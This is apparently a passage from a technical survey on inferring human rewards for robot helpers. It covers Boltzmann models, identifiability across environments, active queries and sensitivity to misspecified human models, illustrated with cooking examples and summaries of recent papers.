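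The paper proposes adding *normative assumptions*, which say what counts as a reasonable decision or a plausible reward and which no observation could establish. People must share many of these, or they wouldn't agree as often as they do about what others want. One such assumption is that β is positive, which rules out the contrary toast-maker. Every Boltzmann robot is built on it, though it usually goes unstated. For these robots, the theorem is therefore more a reason to write the assumptions down than a practical obstacle. It is a stronger objection to dropping the Boltzmann rule and letting a large flexible model learn both how people choose and what they want.

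Another response is to learn the planner from tasks where the reward is known. Calibration does this for β, including its sign, and *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried it for the whole planning procedure, using a planner trained by gradient descent. Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias, but the trainable planner was so much less accurate than an exact one that the loss far exceeded this gain. The paper recommends a compromise that combines data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

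Using known rewards still requires assuming that people wanted what the experimenter paid them to want, and that they choose the same way at home. Both assumptions are much easier to defend than a general claim about human rationality.

A robot may be unable to infer a person's reward even when it knows their bias exactly. People seem to discount the future *hyperbolically*, giving a reward t steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + t), which falls steeply at first and then levels off. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of joining a gym, which has a reward of −1, followed by exercise at −16 and then health benefits at 30. Beforehand, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. The paper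 proves that when people discount in any such inconsistent way, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to find the plan that is best for them. The behaviour of a Boltzmann chooser with exponential discounting does contain enough, as long as the environment stays the same.

### Attention that varies from choice to choice

A single unknown β rescales the whole reward, and the order of the options survives. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows what happens if β differs between comparisons because people notice some differences more easily than others. For a choice between two options that differ in value by Δ, the log odds are

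ℓ = η + βΔ

Here β measures how much attention the person gives to this comparison, and η is a default, such as a habit of taking the option on the left.

Someone who picks each of two stock cubes half the time may not care which they get, or may care a great deal about salt but not have seen the salt content, which is in small print on the back. Xing calls the first choice "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". Under the ordinary Boltzmann model, an even split always implies that the two options are close in reward.

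More choices of the same kind can't separate the effects of reward, attention and defaults. For any reward function and any levels of attention β, the model reproduces the data exactly if each default is set to η = ℓ − βΔ, where ℓ is the observed log-odds of the choice and Δ is the difference in reward. Without defaults, the option chosen more often must be the better one, but the choices still don't determine how much better it is, because β = ℓ/Δ fits a difference of any size with the right sign.

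A standard fit can get even the order wrong. In Xing's example, option A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. The person compares B with C carefully and the other pairs carelessly, with these results:

| Comparison | Difference in value | Attention (β) | Picks the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A or C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B or C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

In each comparison, most of the choices favor the better option. But a model with one score per option and a single β for all comparisons ranks B above A, because it accounts for B's lopsided win over C by giving B a very high score. More data would only increase the model's confidence in this ranking.

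Low attention also makes each choice less informative. Halving β roughly quadruples the number of choices needed to learn which of two options is better. According to Xing's bound, when β = 0.2 and the two rewards differ by 1, the robot must observe more than 80 choices to be right 95 per cent of the time.

The evidence that this happens in practice is suggestive at best. If a single score per option explained people's choices, the log odds around any loop of comparisons would add up to zero. Xing tested this on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. About 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds came from loops that did not add up to zero, compared with the 2.5 per cent expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The excess is real but small, and Xing points out that pooling voters with different tastes and questions could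 cause it without any lapse of attention.

A practical remedy is for the robot to change what people attend to. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of the task its own β and has the robot request further demonstrations in which the person concentrates on named features. The likelihood for these demonstrations uses a high β for the named features and a low β for the rest, but the reward weights are the same for all demonstrations. If the cook still ignores the salt after the robot has asked them to concentrate on it, they most likely don't mind it. This relies on people attending to what the robot asks them to, and probably works better for salt than for something they find hard to judge.

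### When the task, the robot or the kitchen changes

Potential shaping and redistribution are harmless only under the dynamics and discount factor that the person faced. The shaped soup reward gives 18 for putting the pot on the stove, −2 for each moment of waiting and −17 for finishing. A robot that maximizes this reward with the person's discount factor of 0.9 makes soup. At a discount factor of 0.8, making soup is worth 18 − 0.8 × 17 = 4.4, while putting the pot on the stove and waiting forever is worth 18 − 0.8 × 2/0.2 = 10, so the robot would never finish the soup. With a larger potential of 40, lowering the discount factor to 0.89 is enough to have the same effect.

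A person's choices alone don't reveal their discount factor without further assumptions, so designers usually pick one. They could easily pick a different one for the robot's planner by accident.

Redistribution causes the same kind of trouble when the odds change. Suppose the robot is better at making stock than the person, and succeeds nine times in ten instead of half the time. These three rewards fit the person's behaviour equally well:

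| Reward if the stock works | Reward if it fails | Average at 50% success | Average at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 1 | −0.6 |

The robot's extra skill helps under the first reward, makes no difference under the second and does harm under the third. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, the inferred reward can have any expected value and still match the data. Skalse and Abate add that even a slight change to the dynamics in a single state allows the inferred reward to be as far from the true one as their distance measure permits.

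These theorems describe the worst case and assume that rewards can be arbitrarily large. If every reward lies between −10 and 10, a rise in the success rate from 50 to 51 per cent leaves the average between 0.82 and 1.18, while a rise to 90 per cent leaves it anywhere between −6.2 and 8.2. The result about dynamics also depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. A sensible prior therefore resolves much of the ambiguity that the data can't, by giving almost no probability to a cook who hopes the stock will fail.

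Changed dynamics are normal for a robot teammate, because the robot is part of the person's environment. The consequences of the person's actions change when a robot that has watched them cook alone starts to help, when a software update makes it faster, or when a fault stops its blender. If the blender breaks, the next decision may depend on the value of toasting after a chop, which the best-response likelihood never used.

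Economists have the same difficulty, since they often infer preferences to predict the effects of untried changes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study that estimated Danish car buyers' preferences under very high taxes on new cars, then used the estimates to predict what buyers would do if the tax fell. Such a prediction can depend partly on the convention used to fix the reward.

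A designer can check whether the ambiguity matters before changing anything. The designer applies a few shapings and redistributions that keep the inferred reward within plausible limits, varies the values of the robot's worse replies, and computes the robot's plan in the new situation under each version. The ambiguity doesn't matter for that change if the plans agree. If they differ, the robot needs a different kind of evidence, because more observations of the old situation won't help.

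## Choosing observations that narrow the possible rewards

When more of the same observations can't settle a question about the reward, the designer has to change the situation. The designer can remove the ambiguity left by potential shaping by changing how the kitchen responds to the person, and can learn how much the robot's mistakes reduce the person's reward by changing how the robot replies.

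### One person in two environments

A change to the reward that has no effect on behaviour in one environment often affects it in another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out when two environments are enough. They assume that the person follows the soft Bellman equation with a known β and has the same reward function in both. In an environment with dynamics T and discount factor γ, the hidden changes are the potential-shaping terms w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′), where w is minus the potential. A change stays hidden in a second environment, with dynamics T̃ and discount factor γ̃, only if it also has that environment's form:

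w(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_s′ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′) for every s and a

Cao and colleagues call the two environments *value-distinguishing* if w or w̃ is constant in every solution of this equation. The person's behaviour in both environments then determines the reward up to an added constant.

A two-state kitchen shows how this works. A cook stands at the table or the stove, and at each step either stays or walks to the other place. Walking costs 1, staying at the table earns 0 and staying at the stove earns 1. With β = 1, the cook behaves like this in a long session with γ = 0.9, and in a session that will end after one more move, so that γ = 0:

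| | Long session | One move left |
|---|---|---|
| walks from table to stove | 59% | 27% |
| walks from stove to table | 3% | 12% |

On its own, the long session also fits a cook who enjoys walking to the stove and doesn't care what happens afterwards. With one move left, such a cook would still walk there 59 per cent of the time. The observed rate was 27 per cent, which rules this explanation out.

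With one move left, the log odds of walking to the stove are −1, which is the immediate cost of walking. In the long session they are 0.35. The increase of 1.35 is 0.9 times the difference in future value between the stove and the table, so that difference is 1.5. The log probability of staying at the stove is 0.85 higher than that of staying at the table. Adding (1 − 0.9) × 1.5 to 0.85 gives the correct difference in reward, 1.

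Kleine Büning and colleagues note that a discount factor of γ is equivalent to a session that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. A designer can therefore change a person's effective discount factor by changing how long they expect the session to last, which is easier than making them more patient.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a computable test. T¹_a and T²_a are the matrices of transition probabilities under action a in the two environments. The test places I − γ₁T¹_a beside I − γ₂T²_a for each action and stacks these pairs into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The matrix has 2|S| columns, one for each state's unknown value in each environment, and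 the required rank is one less because the constant remains undetermined. The cook's matrix has four columns and rank 3, so it passes the test.

Cao and colleagues also tried the method on a random problem with 10 states and five actions. They first gave it the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95, and six runs from different starting points all reproduced the behaviour but missed the true reward. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the runs recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

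### When a second environment doesn't help

Suppose the two states are "oven on" and "oven off", and a timer switches between them whatever the cook does. As with the time on the clock, the cook's choices don't show whether they like having the oven on, even if the discount factor changes. Rolland and colleagues prove more generally that if part of the state evolves on its own, no number of environments will identify the reward, even if that part evolves differently in each.

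Not knowing this preference is harmless while nobody can control the oven. But a robot may be able to reset a timer that the person can't reach, and then it needs to know the preference. One remedy is to let the person control the timer for a while, so that their choices provide evidence of what they prefer.

Two environments can also pass the test and still be too similar to be useful. If the cook's discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, an error of 0.01 in one measured log probability could shift the inferred difference in future value by about 0.9. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0, the shift would be about 0.01. Rolland and colleagues warn that rank is very sensitive to small errors in the estimated dynamics, so a matrix built from data may pass when the true one would fail. A more useful check is to change the measured probabilities slightly and see how much the inferred reward changes.

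The calculation also assumes that β is the same in both sessions. A cook who rushes the last move may choose less carefully, which would make the inferred penalty for walking too small.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments. Their agent never makes mistakes, so its choices don't reveal the scale of its rewards, and they fix that scale at 0 to 1. They prove that a small, logarithmic number of experiments is enough if the learner can create any dynamics. For example, a learner could offer someone a choice between a middling dinner for certain and a gamble that gives the best dinner with probability p and the worst otherwise. The person takes the gamble whenever p exceeds the value of the middling dinner. Setting p at the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range each time, so ten choices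 locate the value to within one part in a thousand. A noisy chooser would need many more, because choices are hardest when the options are close in value. If the learner has only a fixed set of environments to try, Amin and Singh show that picking the most informative one at each step is close to the best strategy.

### The robot as part of the environment

A robot teammate can change the environment by adopting a different policy, while a passive observer must wait for it to change or ask someone to change it.

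Kleine Büning and colleagues build a learning method on this, for their game in which the robot announces its policy before each episode. They first prove that if the robot can create any dynamics for the person, then some policy would make a perfectly rational person's response reveal the reward, which depends only on the state, up to scale and an added constant. With three or more states, such a policy must leave the person exactly indifferent between some actions, since otherwise a slightly different reward would explain the same response. The robot can arrange that only if it already knows the reward, but it can check a guess in a single episode.

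Their practical algorithm needs no such control over the dynamics:

1. Announce a policy and observe the person's complete response.
2. Add the linear inequalities that this response implies. Each one says that an action the person chose was at least as good as an alternative.
3. Use linear programming, with a randomly drawn objective, to find a reward that satisfies every inequality so far.
4. Compute the best joint plan for that reward, announce the robot's half of it and repeat.

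The robot acts on a reward that could be true, without deliberately experimenting. If that reward is wrong, the person's response may reveal the error. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the average loss per episode falls to zero if two conditions hold. First, the person responds optimally and breaks ties at random. Second, whenever a candidate reward leads to a bad joint plan, at least one of the person's best responses to that plan would be a mistake under that candidate. Without the second condition, the robot could follow a bad plan forever without seeing evidence against the candidate reward.

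For Boltzmann-rational people, a posterior over the reward and β replaces the inequalities, and the robot samples from it by MCMC. Planning also becomes harder, because the best policy to announce can depend on where the episode starts.

They tested both versions in simulation. In one task, the person steers a cart through a 7-by-7 grid to collect three rewards worth 1, 2 and 3. All the doors are locked, and at each step the robot, which doesn't know where the rewards are, can open two of the four doors around the cart. The other task used random problems with 200 states. With rational partners, the loss per episode soon fell well below that of ordinary IRL, which used only the response to the first policy. With noisy partners (β = 10, unknown to the robot), extra observations under the first policy helped somewhat, but observations under new policies helped much more. The first policy was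 random, so the comparison shows the benefit of varying a poor environment and is weaker evidence for the benefit of varying a well-chosen one. The experiments also assume that people understand a whole policy when the robot announces it, which is more plausible for a maze layout than for a kitchen helper.

### People in different groups

A human colleague is part of the environment too. If Ana chops whenever she works with Ben, she may like chopping, or she may do it because Ben wants it done. Watching Ana work with Carla helps distinguish these explanations.

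Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, give each person i a private reward r_i and an altruism level λ_i. In a group of n people, person i acts on

R_i = r_i + (λ_i / (n − 1)) Σ_{k≠i} r_k

A λ of 0 means the person is selfish, and a negative λ means they want the others to do badly. The rank condition has the same form as before, except that the two sets of dynamics now come from the behavior of two different groups of colleagues. If the person is selfish, meeting this condition identifies their private reward up to a constant. Otherwise, their choices also depend on the colleagues' rewards, so the observer has to determine those as well.

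The main theorem covers n + 1 people, each of whom the observer sees in two groups. Their behaviour determines every altruism level exactly, and every private reward up to a constant, if and only if the rank condition holds for each person's pair of groups. At best, three groups are enough. For example, three cooks who work two to a shift form three pairs, and each cook appears in two of them.

In random three-player games with 512 states, Villin and Dimitrakakis compared demonstrations from one group with demonstrations from four, keeping the total number the same. They scaled errors so that random guessing scores 1. For their preferred method, which estimates the players' policies first and then looks for rewards that would make those policies nearly stable, the error in altruism fell from 0.352 to 0.024. For a second method, which assumes an exact equilibrium, it fell only from 0.059 to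 0.040, so the benefit of more groups depends heavily on the method. More groups aren't always better when the total is fixed, because each group provides fewer demonstrations.

They also simulated three mildly antisocial chefs in a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. One wanted to deliver meals, one to cook and one to do both. Observing all three pairs reduced the error in the inferred private rewards from 0.225 to 0.016. They then replaced one chef with a program that gave a chosen weight to its partner's inferred reward. With rewards inferred from three pairs, the program helped its partner about as much as one that knew the true rewards. A rival method used only one pair, so the reward it inferred mixed what the partner wanted with how the partner felt about others. Giving that reward more weight didn't help the partner and sometimes did harm.

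The theorem requires a person to be equally altruistic towards everyone. If Ana likes Ben and dislikes Carla, this model will attribute the difference to her private reward or infer the wrong altruism level. The theorem also assumes that colleagues know one another's rewards, which suits an established team better than a new one.

### Announced replies and invited corrections

In the tomato dinner, people who expected the robot's best reply never revealed v, the value to a soup-maker of a chop followed by toast. The robot can uncover it by announcing a different plan. Suppose the person has said that they want soup, and β = 1:

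| Announced plan | Value of chopping minus slicing | How often they chop |
|---|---|---|
| purée after a chop, toast after a slice | 3 − 1 = 2 | 88% |
| toast whatever the person does | v − 1 | 27% if v = 0, 87% if v = 2.9 |

If v is 0, the log odds of chopping are 2 under the first plan and −1 under the second. The difference, 3, is how much better puréeing is than toasting after a chop.

Under the second plan, telling v = 0 from v = 2.9 at odds of 20 to 1 takes about three evenings on average. If v is 0, a soup-maker loses about 2 units of reward each evening, or about 6.4 in all.

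Inviting a correction sacrifices less reward. After a chop, the robot reaches for the bread and pauses so the person can redirect it to the blender, which takes 0.5 off the reward for the bother. If v is 0, redirecting is worth 2.5 and letting the robot carry on is worth 0, so people redirect it 92 per cent of the time. If v is 2.9, they redirect it 40 per cent of the time. Reaching the same odds now takes about five occasions, but each loses only 0.7, for a total of 3.4.

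Both tests are safer than making toast without warning. If v were −10, a person who knew the plan would almost never chop, and the robot could learn from that avoidance. But the pause protects the person only if they are watching. If they look away one time in 20, the robot will sometimes make toast that they would have stopped, and take their silence as approval. The robot should count silence as evidence only when it has some sign that the person noticed.

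### Actions and questions chosen for information

These tests target one number. More generally, a robot can score each possible action or question x by how much it expects the response c to change its belief. Ghosal and colleagues write this as

max over x of E_c [ KL( P(θ | c, x) ‖ P(θ) ) ]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new belief is from the old one. In Dragan's version for robot actions, the robot adds this expected information to the reward it expects under its current estimate of θ.

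A helper can often learn the most by leaving the revealing choice to the person. In the tomato dinner, the robot starts from even odds, with β = 1, and can set out the bread, set out the blender or wait. If it sets out the bread, people chop equally often whichever dish they want, so it gains no information. If it sets out the blender, it expects to gain 0.13 bits. If it waits, and people expect it to make its best reply, it expects to gain 0.30 bits.

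Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, build a planner around this idea. They define a *critical decision point* as a state in which people with different goals would take clearly different actions. To find such states, they add up the disagreement between the predicted actions for every pair of goals. When a person might be making salad or stew, the robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients and leaves the person to put the kale in the bowl or the pan. The planner looks four moves ahead, favouring actions that are useful for many recipes and futures that would change the robot's belief. (The printed algorithm minimises a sum to which it adds the disagreement. To match the description, it should subtract it.)

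They simulated 30 recipes that averaged 18.7 steps. Their robot caused 0.70 extra steps, compared with 7.02 for a planner based on information gain, 9.46 for a version that ignored earlier actions, and 11.0 for Bayesian Delegation, which updates a belief but doesn't seek out revealing choices. The information-gain planner was also rewarded for acting on whichever recipe currently seemed likeliest, so its extra steps may come from committing too early rather than from seeking information. The simulated cooks followed valid recipes without mistakes and never changed their minds. In the two trials with a real robot, one of the researchers played the cook.

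By asking questions, the robot can observe choices that would never come up during the task. A good question is easy for the person to answer, but its answer is hard for the robot to predict, as Biyik, Losey and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. The expected information from a question is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew θ. If the robot asks the person to choose between two nearly identical soups, it may be completely unsure of the answer, but the person is unsure too, so the robot learns almost nothing.

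*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) aims questions at the features that earlier demonstrations taught badly. The robot keeps its belief about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the others and then picks the pair of movements whose comparison should be most informative. In simulation, this improved the learned behaviour by 13 per cent on average after five questions, compared with the standard method. It also improved the result in a study with 12 people. Giving them a sentence that said which feature to focus on improved the result too, and reduced their workload. The researchers told the robot which features earlier teaching had neglected, so the study doesn't include the errors the robot would make in identifying them itself.

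### When a test is worth its cost

An observation can reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward without improving its decisions. After one chop, the robot assigns soup a probability of 0.77, and puréeing has an expected reward of 2.30. If it knew the dish, it could expect 2.53. A perfectly reliable answer would add only 0.23, so the robot shouldn't ask if interrupting the person would lower the reward by more than that. After a slice, the robot is still unsure of the dish, but toasting is at least as good as puréeing for both, so an answer wouldn't improve this evening's choice. A robot rewarded for every bit of information would ask anyway. It is better to value a test by how much it improves later decisions, including those on future evenings, and to use information gain when that calculation is too slow.

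Physical tests also carry risks that simulated ones don't. Merker and colleagues showed people simulated movements because a real arm couldn't safely carry out arbitrary ones. A safety filter would reduce the risk, but people would then see only acceptable movements, and a reward learned from those can overrate unacceptable ones.

People may also change their behaviour because of the test. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, point out that people learn about the robot from the questions it asks. If every option the robot shows has the dishes stacked, the person may conclude that it already knows about stacking and stop demonstrating it. Telling people what to focus on has a similar side effect. In some of Merker and colleagues' simulations, learning improved at first and then got worse, because answers about one feature gave no information about how to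 balance it against the others. They suggest widening the instruction as the robot learns, but haven't tested this with people.

A person who has seen the robot make toast for no apparent reason on several evenings may start to expect random replies. A robot that still uses the best-response likelihood will then infer too much from a chop, putting its belief in soup at 0.77 instead of 0.62. Telling people when a test begins and ends should reduce this problem, and it lets the designer separate test evenings from ordinary ones in the data.

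## Detecting and limiting errors in the human model

More observations, however well the robot chooses them, only help if its likelihood model roughly matches how the person decides. Random slips fit the model easily. If a soup-maker accidentally slices the tomatoes one evening in eight, independently of other evenings, β = 1 describes the record well. But the soup-maker might slice every evening because that is how they learned to prepare tomatoes. Lowering β then makes each slice more probable, but at any positive β the model still makes chopping more likely than slicing for a soup-maker. This error is *systematic*, meaning that it keeps going in the same direction and so doesn't average out.

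### Mistakes that repeat

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter with three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter has taken route A four days in a row. A Boltzmann model given the commuter's reward still predicts route B with high confidence on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones.

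Their alternative is to assume that the person makes one noisy choice of a whole policy π and then sticks to it:

P(π) ∝ μ(π) · exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the policy's expected total reward, and μ(π) is its starting weight. Low values of the parameter α give more starting weight to policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state. Laidlaw and Dragan use α = 0.2.

In the tomato dinner, a policy is just the share of evenings, x, on which the person slices. With the best-response values, it is worth 3 − 2x per dinner to a soup-maker and 1 + x to someone who wants tomato toast. At β = 1 and α = 0.2, a run of slices has these effects:

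| Slices in a row | Chance a soup-maker slices next: Boltzmann | Policy version | Belief in soup: Boltzmann | Policy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.0007 | 0.17 |

The ordinary model treats every slice as new evidence against soup. In the policy version, one habit explains the whole run of slices, so later slices add little evidence, and even an endless run leaves the belief in soup at 0.15. However, the robot also learns less from someone who slices because they want toast.

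Laidlaw and Dragan tested predictions on recorded games of pairs of people playing Overcooked in three kitchen layouts. Both the Boltzmann model and an optimal policy predicted people's actions no better than random guessing, even though they had the correct reward. The policy distribution predicted nearly as well as a model trained to imitate recordings of other players, although its only human data were the earlier moves in the same game, which amounted to minutes of play. Laidlaw and Dragan also trained robot partners on each model. Partners trained on the policy distribution did better than those trained on the Boltzmann model, but the test partner was a program that imitated people rather than a person. Letting the robot remember its partner's earlier moves made little difference, which is odd if the gain comes from adapting to habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that robots with this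 memory are hard to train.

They conclude that a model can't recover an unknown reward if it can't explain behaviour when the reward is known. This goes further than their evidence, since they didn't infer any rewards, and Milli and Dragan's example with two goals shows that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse at inferring goals. But a robot that multiplies the likelihoods of repeated choices as if they were independent will be overconfident whenever people have habits.

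### Eight models of a human builder

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) compared eight human models as simulated builders for training an assistant in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The assistant helps a person build a house but can't see the plan, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses.

Two of the eight models pursue the reward. One uses the training method PPO with a bonus for randomness, which approximates the Boltzmann model, and the other uses the game-playing algorithm AlphaZero. Three models imitate recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions, nine of them with an expert helper. The last three use piKL, which combines imitation with planning. The table shows the imitation and piKL models that learned from all the sessions. Cross-entropy is the average negative log of the probability that the model gave to people's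 actions, so lower is better.

| Builder | Cross-entropy, people building alone | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| people | – | 42% | 95% |

Assuming the usual natural logarithms, a uniform distribution over the roughly 20,000 possible actions would score 9.9. The Boltzmann-like builder scored worse because it gave almost no probability to many actions that people took. It also built more than twice as much as people did in the first five minutes.

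Too high a β may explain some of this, since a noisier builder would have been slower and less surprised. But Laidlaw and colleagues also found that imitation worked better when the model was given the session's history as well as its current state. Stable habits or differences in skill between the five people can explain that result, but independent noise can't.

Pure imitation has the opposite fault. Its small errors accumulate, so it builds too slowly. In its basic form, piKL multiplies the two ingredients:

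P(a | s; θ) ∝ π_im(a | s) · exp(β Q(s, a; θ))

Here π_im is the imitation model's probability. Suppose people slice tomatoes 80 per cent of the time out of habit, whatever the dish. At β = 1, a soup-maker then chops 65 per cent of the time instead of 88. Observing a slice lowers the belief in soup from 0.50 to 0.28, instead of to 0.14. Observing a chop raises it from 0.50 to 0.89, instead of to 0.77, because chopping goes against habit.

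Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for each of the eight builders, then paired each assistant with the other seven builders. The piKL builders seemed to produce the best assistants. A kitchen designer could copy the method, but would need recordings of people whose goals are known, as the builders' goals were.

### When a bias is informative

A systematic error does less harm if the robot's model of the person includes it, and the error can even help the robot infer the reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of departure from perfect choice, including random noise, optimism, loss aversion and several forms of short-sightedness. They gave the robot each person's exact bias and tested it on 20 small random problems with 64 candidate rewards. They scored it by log loss, the −log of the probability it gave to the true reward.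 After 30 observed steps, every kind of departure except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the robot learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person.

A simulated driver who merges between two cars shows why. There were four possible rewards, which differed partly in how much the driver cared about speed:

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
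| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

A robot that learned nothing would score log 4, or 1.386. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever their reward function, so the robot learns almost nothing about it from watching them. Short-sighted drivers who care enough about speed leave the road to overtake, while the others merge. Because their behaviour varies with their reward function, the robot can learn more from it, even when the driving is bad.

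Chan and colleagues picked the most informative strength of each bias after the fact, so their result shows that a bias can help, not that people's actual biases do. The benefit also depends on the robot modeling the person correctly. When the robot assumed a Boltzmann person with β = 10 and the person had some other bias, it could do worse than if it had ignored the evidence and kept its prior. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their horizon, and the robot infers that they don't much want the larger one.

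An approximate model of the bias was often enough. When the robot assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, it usually did much better than with the Boltzmann assumption. It also did better when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. Fixing β at 10 probably understates how well the Boltzmann model can perform. In the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, calibrating β removed much of the loss for myopic people.

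### How far a small error can spread

No model of a person will be exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate set out to characterise exactly which departures each common model tolerates. For the Boltzmann model, the main condition is that the person's most frequent action in every state is an optimal one. With unlimited data, the robot infers values from the log frequencies of the actions, so the best actions under the inferred reward are the ones the person takes most often. If those are optimal, the robot infers the right behaviour, whatever the rest of the noise looks like. When a soup-maker who should chop slices 40 per cent of the time, the robot still infers that chopping is better, although at β = 1 it puts the value of chopping over slicing at 0.4 instead of 2. If the soup-maker usually slices out of habit, the robot wrongly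 infers that slicing is better.

Errors about the discount factor are harder to tolerate. A cook with a discount factor of 0.9 behaves identically under the original soup reward and the shaped one, so the robot must draw the same conclusion in both cases. If the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.8, at which the two rewards lead to different behaviour, its conclusion is wrong in at least one case. The same argument applies to smaller errors in the discount factor when the potentials are larger, and to errors about how actions change the state.

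When two actions are nearly tied in value, a small error in the human model can also reverse the inferred preference. At β = 1, someone for whom chopping is better by 0.001 chops 50.025 per cent of the time, compared with 49.975 per cent if it is worse by 0.001, so an error of 0.05 percentage points can be enough.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one alarming result and one reassuring one. They measure the human model's error by the KL divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and the assumed ones. The robot's estimate, θ̃, is the single θ that makes the data most probable, and θ* is the true value.

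One theorem shows that when actions are continuous, a tiny error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward parameters θ. For any assumed model, recorded data and tolerance, there is a possible person whose choice probabilities stay within that tolerance of the model, measured by KL divergence, in every state and for every reward. Yet the squared error in the θ inferred for this person is more than half the largest possible. The construction starts with the assumed model and a true θ far from the one the robot will infer. For that θ only, it adds a tall, very narrow spike of probability density at each recorded action. The spikes make the recorded actions the person's most likely ones, but are so narrow that they hardly change the KL divergence. The robot's model leaves them out, so the robot infers the wrong θ.

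The construction fits the person to data the robot has already collected. If the spikes hold a thousandth of the person's probability in total, the chance that ten recorded actions all land in them is about 1 in 10³⁰. So this person could exist, but would almost never produce the misleading data.

The reassuring theorem averages over the data that the person would really produce:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E_s[ KL(true choices in s ‖ assumed choices in s) ]

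The average on the right runs over the states that the person visits. The constant c comes from assuming *strong log-concavity*, which means that the log probability of any action, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least c. The printed proof drops a term that could be negative, but with unlimited data the bound follows from log-concavity of the robot's model alone. The inferred θ̃ fits the data better than θ* does, but the improvement can't exceed the KL divergence at θ*. By log-concavity, θ̃ could be far from θ* only if the improvement were large.

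For example, let θ, the weight on speed, lie between −2 and 2, and let β = 1. The person chooses between a fast and an ordinary way of doing a job, which differ by one unit of speed. Here c is 0.105. If θ* is 1, the model predicts that the person will choose the fast way 73 per cent of the time. Suppose the person actually chooses it 80 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is then 0.013, so the error in θ can be at most 0.50. The robot infers a θ of 1.39, an error of 0.39.

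Log-concavity can fail without spikes. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. Seeing the person go up then supports two separate ranges of θ, and a slight error in the model can move the estimate from one to the other. Household tasks could easily have this structure. For example, someone may use the large pot because they want a lot of soup or because they hate cleaning up splashes.

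The reassuring theorem is consistent with the near-ties because a small error in θ can still reverse the order of two options. Mistaking a value of 0.001 for −0.001 does this, though Hong and colleagues count the resulting error of 0.002 in θ as negligible. The reversal does little harm while the stakes are that small, but it matters if the robot later uses the reward where the same preference has large consequences.

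The disagreement about the discount factor has another source. Hong and colleagues bound the effect of a wrong discount factor in proportion to the size of the mistake, but they assume that the data identify θ uniquely, which rules out the pair of soup rewards above. The bound is also very loose. With two actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it allows a KL divergence of 10.9, so it shows only that the effect shrinks to zero as the mistake does. This analysis is somewhat reassuring for a designer with a few well-understood reward weights, but a designer who represents the reward with a large network is closer to the conditions of the pessimistic results.

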